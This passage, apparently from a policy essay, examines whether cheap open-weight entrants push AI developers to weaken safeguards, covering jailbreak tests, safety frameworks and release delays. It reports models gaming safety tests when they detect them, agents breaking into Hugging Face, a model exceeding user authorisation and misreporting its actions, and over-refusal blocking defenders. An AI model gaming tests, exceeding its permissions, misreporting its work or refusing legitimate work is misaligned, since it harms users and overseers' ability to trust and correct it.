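The costs assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own software with little skill or effort. An expert could probably do better, and the two strongest models might fail against attacks that FAR.AI did not try.

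Google is one of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain Gemini's weak result. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. Strong safeguards seem to depend on a company's priorities as well as its budget. The developer of a closed model can at least fix a weakness for all its users at once.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), which FAR.AI released in February, tested whether models would write persuasive messages on topics such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request without any jailbreak, while GPT and Claude models agreed to almost none.

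GPT and Claude did better in this test than in a similar one in August 2025, while Gemini did worse. All three developers faced the same cheap entrants, so competition from entrants cannot by itself explain why their results moved in opposite directions. It might still have affected Google more than the others, but the test came several months before entrants became serious rivals for coding and agent work.

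### When a refusal does harm

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers, but it would be useless, including to people who protect computer systems. Finding a flaw in order to repair it involves much of the same work as finding one to exploit.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents were breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help after a commercial frontier model refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos considers this overstated, because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

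The Hugging Face case is a single incident, but it shows how a safeguard can lead a legitimate customer to use an entrant's model instead. An incumbent that loses enough customers this way has a reason to loosen its filters. If it can loosen them only for trusted defenders, misuse need not become easier. But on a test that counts only refusals, the incumbent's model would score as less safe whether or not misuse became easier.

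Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common jailbreaks. A developer could not raise its score simply by refusing more requests, and a business could use the index to see whether a cautious model would interfere with ordinary work.

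### Causes, harm and the testers' interests

Most of these tests compare different companies' models at one moment, so they can show a difference in safety but not its cause. A model may do poorly because its developer has little money, little experience or other priorities, and the developer might have made the same choices without competitors. To detect whether a leading developer lowered its standards in response to cheaper entrants, researchers would at least need results from the same tests on its successive models.

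The tests are even weaker evidence of how much harm follows. CAISI's biology test scored whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. A permissive model that gives wrong instructions may be less dangerous than a stricter one whose rare harmful answers are accurate. The tests also don't measure how many people try to misuse each model, or what those people could have found elsewhere.

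Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. If models behave more safely when they detect a test, their scores will overstate their safety. This could inflate American models' scores slightly more, since they still detect tests more often.

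The testers have their own interests. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Officials can also influence what the public learns and when. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

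CAISI has nevertheless published findings that favour Chinese companies. It reported GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, and it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. For the V4 Pro report, CAISI committed to a set of ability tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look worst.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further than the testers in November, warning that Chinese models can differ from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. This is possible, but ordinary tests cannot confirm it, and American models might have hidden faults too. The committee also wants the United States to build its own competitor to the Chinese open-weight models, so it has a reason to stress their risks.

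Results deserve more weight when testers with different loyalties agree. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chinese researchers, found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the most consistently safe of the American and Chinese models it compared. The others, including Google's and xAI's, each did well on some tests and poorly on others. Every model was highly vulnerable to deliberate attack, with safety rates below 6% in the worst cases.

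## What company safety policies say about competitors

In their safety frameworks, AI companies give some of their reasons for choosing particular safeguards, and several say they may do less on safety if a competitor does less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London, examined the frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations compared the risk from their own models with the risk from competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

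### How competitors entered the texts

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote a much wider exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

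OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nothing similar in their first frameworks, but both added a provision about competitors in 2025.

| Date | Company | Position on competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | May loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | May follow its own protocols only if others adopt similar ones |
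| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Judge a model partly by what it adds to existing models or tools |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if another developer has a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Drops the February line but keeps narrower comparisons |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No longer promises to meet its full safety standard whatever others do |

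Cheap entrants probably did not cause the early clauses. Anthropic wrote both of its exceptions before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Four other companies published theirs within weeks of R1, but the Seoul commitments explain the timing better, because they had made that February's summit in Paris the deadline for frameworks. OpenAI's clause came more than a year before entrants' models could do much of the work that incumbents are paid for. Anthropic's change of February 2026 coincided with a surge in the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, but Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and had probably started before the surge.

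### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires such safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

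If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of risk, provided that it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

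Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover Critical models, but it allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards rather than abandon them. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers only to a competitor releasing such a model, but the full clause applies even if the competitor has only developed one.

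The last condition is easy to meet when the competitor's safeguards are weak, because OpenAI's need only be more protective. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten attack-building tasks, so a model that refused two would be more protective on that test. The main limit is therefore the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose when deciding whether to recommend releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI does not apply the four conditions to this routine comparison. But it promises to publish its reasons for releasing a major model, so outsiders might still learn that a competitor's model influenced the decision.

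OpenAI was still applying this framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for the first time, in hacking. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, does not mention competitors in its rule for accepting risk. But OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document did not cancel the clause about competitors. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its newer safety practices in training.

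### Google DeepMind's comparison with public models

Google DeepMind's provision, from February 2025, was the broadest of these. The company wrote that it might not adopt the protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Much of the framework therefore depended on what other developers did, and unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind set no test for when the condition applied.

Google DeepMind removed the line in September 2025, but the new version of its policy still said that some protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It also allowed the company to lower the security around a model's weights if publicly available models were about as capable and less secure.

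Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026), when a model could give dangerous help to a malicious user, the company decides whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. It bases this decision partly on what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few protections, the company reasons, the risk added by its own release "is likely low".

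For models that could automate AI research, by contrast, Google's policy does not list other companies' models among the factors for deployment. This distinction is sensible because a malicious user can switch to a competitor's less protected model, but the existence of that model does not make Google's own model less likely to act unsafely.

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security level for misuse risks, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The commentary describes the update as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Version 3.1 was still the latest that Google DeepMind listed in late July 2026.

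### The argument from marginal risk

All these provisions depend on the idea of marginal risk. If a terrorist can download a model that helps make a weapon, a filter on an equally capable closed model may not prevent anything. The closed model's developer still pays for the filter, and legitimate users still face mistaken refusals. Anthropic argued in its earlier policy that lowering its safeguards in such a case would add only a "small" amount of risk. OpenAI wrote that a competitor's carelessness could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve.

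The argument is most convincing for protecting weights against theft, since nobody needs to steal a model if an equally good one is free. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers appears to allow the comparison in this case.

No framework in the review gives commercial disadvantage as a reason for matching competitors' lower safety standards, though the review suggests that companies may well be worried about it. Matching the lower standard saves a developer money and time.

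How a competitor's release affects a company's safety policy depends largely on the baseline the policy uses. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so an entrant's new model doesn't change the baseline. Microsoft's framework measures what a model adds to the tools available now, including open-weight models, so each capable open-weight release makes the next model look less dangerous, even if overall risk has risen.

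Under Meta's policy, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means two companies could release equally dangerous models without either model reaching the threshold, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

### GovAI's objections

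To justify relaxing its safeguards because of a competitor, a company has to show that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not add much risk. Williams and colleagues find problems with showing each of these.

Developers find it hard to measure even their own models' abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, the company was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A competitor's published test results may be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. If a company overestimates a competitor's model, it may relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

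Safeguards are even harder to compare because companies keep some of them secret, and a model's answers do not show everything its developer did before release. Two companies may also get the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to judge how well their own safeguards work.

Both problems are smaller when the competitor's model is open-weight, because an incumbent could test the model on its own servers without extra filters, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The problems therefore apply more to comparisons between incumbents than to comparisons with entrants.

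Even if the comparison is accurate, relaxing safeguards may still do harm. Suppose that 100 people want help with an attack. An entrant's model helps anyone who asks, but only 60 of them know about it and can run it. The other 40 try an incumbent's well-known chatbot, which blocks 95% of harmful requests, so two of them get help and the total is 62. If the incumbent relaxes its filters and blocks only 40%, 24 of them get help and the total rises to 84. The change would make no difference only if all 100 could use the entrant's model. An attacker might also get further with two permissive models than with one, if the models are good at different things.

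The argument is very weak for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that the more people use an unsafe model, the more receive bad medical advice or encouragement to harm themselves. A competitor's carelessness does not protect the incumbent's own customers. The risk of losing control also adds up across models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

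Small relaxations also add up. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk, it rises by 34%, although each company could call its own contribution small. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster decline, in which one careless developer leads many others to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer guards against a full race to the bottom, but it would still allow every company to lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful one.

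Companies in other industries rarely get to reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn about legal liability. A worker might develop cancer after asbestos exposure at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine could argue that its negligence made no difference, but some courts would hold them all responsible.

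Given these objections, a company would need evidence about attackers and users, as well as about the competitor's model, to know that relaxing a safeguard would not increase risk. Relaxing one may not increase risk in some cases, but the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined do not explain how companies would get the evidence to know this.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had to pause if the protections were not ready in time.

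Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model be able to make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

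Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, uses the same words.

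Anthropic overstates how unconditional its old policy was. It writes that the previous version committed it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to" what other developers did, but that version already contained the October 2024 exception. Version 3 made that exception the default for the most demanding protections.

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy is firmer than version 2.2 on some existing safeguards. Under version 2.2, a careless competitor could have given Anthropic a reason to lower its protections against biological weapons. Anthropic now says it will maintain or improve these protections, as part of the plans it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does".

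#### What a careless competitor would change

An appendix to Anthropic's safety policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress. The last column of the table covers the case where an entrant with weak safeguards will soon have such a model.

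| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Effect of the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead | The promise no longer applies |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary | The promise no longer applies |
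| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | None |

None of these promises requires a delay when a close competitor is careless, which is the most important case for cheap entrants. One such competitor could be enough to make both promises to delay lapse, even if every other developer was careful. Today's entrants are months behind, so whether they count as close competitors depends largely on what Anthropic means by "soon".

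Anthropic can still choose to pause. It added in April 2026 that it might do so in situations the appendix does not cover, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Both statements leave the decision to the company's judgement at the time, when commercial pressure may be strongest.

The policy makes it harder to use marginal risk as an excuse. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous too, it must explain how its abilities and protections compare with theirs. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the risk report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the officer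 responsible for the policy is enough.

#### The case for and against the change

The best argument for version 3 is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If Anthropic paused while OpenAI continued at full speed, others would have the most advanced AI. A modest promise that a company would keep is also more useful than a stricter one it would break under pressure.

Promises that depend on what other companies do can help too. In the example from Choi and colleagues' model with a first-mover share of 55%, each company waits if it expects the other to wait. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could give companies reason to expect this. But the promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and GovAI's objections suggest that this evidence will be hard to get.

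The argument about setting the pace is less convincing when applied to entrants than to other incumbents. If every incumbent paused, the entrants would catch up, but any that rely on distilling the incumbents' models might then slow down. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports coordination among incumbents more clearly than it supports giving up a promise because of cheaper entrants.

Anthropic also gave up its promise before any competitor had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It did not need a new policy to respond to that situation, because the old exception would have allowed it to. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If lawmakers keep using company practice as their guide, a weaker promise from a leading developer could lower what they expect of every developer.

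Some critics reject the idea that Anthropic is merely keeping up with others. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, have criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. That criticism concerns Anthropic's research as well as its policy, but it exposes a weakness in the collective action argument, which is that each leading developer can give the others as its reason for continuing.

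Anthropic's actions since then give its defenders some support. Version 3 introduced public goals that the company grades itself on. One was to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in November the company delayed its latest model to work on security. Neither example shows what Anthropic would do if a careless competitor were about to overtake it.

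The policy may soon change again. In October, Anthropic said it planned to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Use of the clauses, and the competitors they cover

A company can have a clause that permits weaker safeguards without having used it. Anthropic's changelog, which runs to July 2026, lists no weakened safeguard for which the company cited a competitor's behaviour. It does list requirements that Anthropic relaxed for other reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams towards frequent tests instead of better ones. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one security level to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying the risks at that level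 did not warrant it. Competition might have influenced either decision, but Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

According to an AI-written Techkoll article, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The newspaper's headline linked this to advances in Anthropic's own AI, not to a competitor.

OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause. In August 2026, it instead announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had slowed its training and was adding safeguards. OpenAI may have come closest to the clause's reasoning when it released gpt-oss, which it compared with existing open models. But it did not need the clause, because it judged that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. Google DeepMind's comparison would be harder to detect, because it is one of several factors in an internal decision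 and the passage does not require an announcement.

None of the clauses mentions price or names a company. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI model developer", and Anthropic's version 3 refers to competitors that have, or will soon have, a highly capable model. This wording suggests that the clauses are about other leading developers, as does the call for "collective action among frontier labs" on the pace of development in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Microsoft is the clearest exception because its baseline explicitly includes open-weight models.

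An entrant could nevertheless meet OpenAI's description more easily than another incumbent. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, came close to Claude Mythos Preview in hacking tests, and its safeguards are reportedly cheap to remove. OpenAI could download the model and confirm both points itself, which it could not do with a competitor's closed model. Even if GLM-5.3 or a successor reaches the High threshold, OpenAI would still have to show that relaxing its own safeguards did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

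## Release decisions by incumbents and entrants

No company has announced using a clause that lets it weaken safeguards because of a competitor. But a developer can lower its standards without such a clause, by testing for less time, skipping a report or interpreting its own rules loosely. It can also be more careful than it promised. Incumbents did some of each in 2025 and 2026, and two of the main entrants started taking new precautions.

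### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, so a shorter testing period is not necessarily less thorough, but they are less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

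The Financial Times' sources blamed competition, but the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals, not DeepSeek, which had released R1 less than three months earlier. Rivalry among established companies is a more likely cause than pressure from cheaper entrants.

That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The case for blaming entrants is a little stronger here, because GPT-4.1 was a relatively cheap model for software developers, whose business the entrants also want. But a less capable model may need less testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, told Goldman and Kahn that other AI developers were also releasing models long before the promised documents, or without them.

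In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three later cases for the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.

- In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not cover coding models.
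- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for hacking. OpenAI acknowledged that its protections against the model acting on its own might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It called the wording ambiguous, and said it required those protections only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
- In the same month Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that the older model's published safety evaluations still applied and that it had done further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new report, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model.

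None of these companies was short of money for testing, so lack of time is a better explanation than cost. Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous ability could force Anthropic to slow down while competitors kept building. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

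### OpenAI after DeepSeek-R1

The most direct evidence that an entrant hurried an incumbent comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A week after R1's release in January 2025, Altman wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not say in the post which releases, or whether OpenAI would shorten their testing. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but R1 did not set that date, because Altman had announced before R1 came out that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks.

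R1 probably had more influence on what OpenAI released. At the end of that month, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-source models. In August 2025 the company released the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek was not the only influence, because Meta had been giving away strong models since 2023, but Altman's comment came within days of R1's release.

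In July 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI was delaying its open-weight model for the second time in four weeks because it needed more time to review high-risk areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Moonshot introduced its Kimi K2 model that same week. Entrants therefore seem to have pushed OpenAI towards releasing open weights, which it could not take back, but they do not seem to have stopped it from testing the model first.

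### Models the incumbents held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing to help them find and repair flaws in their own software. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks that exploited them, some for less than $50.

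These results are reason enough for the restriction. But Anthropic also had little to lose by restricting Mythos Preview, because no entrant offered a similar model. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure from an entrant. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did not force this release, because it approached Mythos Preview's hacking ability only two months later. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release.

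OpenAI then held back or slowed several models in a row.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's decision | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| June | Staggered access to GPT-5.6 | A request from the US government, which wanted to approve customers one by one |
| Summer | Paused much of its model development for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Tested Astra further and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability |
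| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first | The model had reached the Critical level |
| 28 September | Cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the government's request. Seetharaman, a Reuters journalist, reported the two-week pause. Axios published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, less than four weeks before the model launched (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The delay was therefore short, though OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

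OpenAI used the time to change its safety practices. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation, encryption of unfinished versions of the model, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This suggests that OpenAI wanted to do more than look careful, since less expensive measures could have achieved that.

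#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two of these tests. It was more likely to exceed what a user had authorised, and less honest in reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

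Both faults would have hurt customers, who do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix the model. The decision is weaker evidence about tests for biological weapons, because few customers would care if a developer dropped those tests.

OpenAI also had political reasons to look responsible. It announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On the same day, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test results still best explain why OpenAI cancelled this particular model, because the political pressure applied to all its models.

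Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Meta to be tempted to take advantage, but did not mention any cheap entrant.

However, OpenAI was already turning customers away. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company in that position loses less by delaying its next model. OpenAI also kept the base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the cancellation cost it weeks of sales rather than the whole investment.

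OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This is the company's own account, but it fits the delays of August and September. OpenAI delayed its models in those months even though entrants were handling a large share of American companies' requests on OpenRouter.

### New precautions at Z.ai and Moonshot

The Chinese developer Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, signed commitments from a Chinese industry alliance that covered red-team testing and greater transparency. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek had published a framework by early June 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 later that month.

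Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company announced the model in mid-August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work because of its hacking ability. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, notes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 attack-building tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws but had not meant to make it so much better at exploiting them.

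The two weeks gave defenders a head start. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and attackers could no longer exploit any that programmers fixed before the release. The restriction ended once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking.

Z.ai's precautions were also incomplete. On 26 August, before the two weeks had passed, it released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. The main model's card compares its abilities on 16 benchmarks but gives no results for refusals or other safeguards.

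Z.ai announced the delay before Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly criticised the release of such models on 17 August, so his criticism did not cause the delay. The Trump administration was considering rules for open-weight models at the time, which may have given Z.ai a reason to look careful. The delay also advertised how capable the model was. None of this rules out Z.ai's explanation, and the jump in test scores supports it.

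#### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot had been less cautious in July. When it launched Kimi K3, it promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it went on to release them even though British and American government testers had just found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks. K3 was much less dangerous than GLM-5.3, though. On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. With their safeguards off, the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

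For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, Moonshot removed hacking material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested versions trained with and without that material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

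| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) are Moonshot's own. By this measure, the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot took more care than it had in July, but it still released a model more than twice as good at this kind of attack. Anyone who wants the removed ability can also try DeepSeek's model.

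Still, few developers publish such a comparison. Removing data also has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because a user who wants to undo the removal has to teach the model the missing skills. Moonshot probably lost few sales by removing the data, since most customers want a model that writes code rather than one that attacks other people's software.

Moonshot says that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It judges this partly by comparison with closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is another marginal-risk baseline. Each time OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot's rule allows it to publish more dangerous weights three months later, without the closed model's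 filters. Incumbents' releases can therefore loosen an entrant's standard, the reverse of entrants eroding incumbents' standards.

Governments may have influenced Moonshot. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to avoid further trouble with the US government. China published draft export controls on AI hacking tools about a week before the launch. Moonshot had to remove the data before it trained the model, so the draft came too late to have caused the removal, unless officials had warned the company in advance.

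Both companies increased their precautions as their models became more capable, which is one form of the catch-up effect. There is no sign that customers asked for these precautions. The models' test results and the risk of government action explain them better.

### Company safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known comparison of companies' safety practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. The grades for July 2025 come from Stocktwits, a financial news site.

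| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
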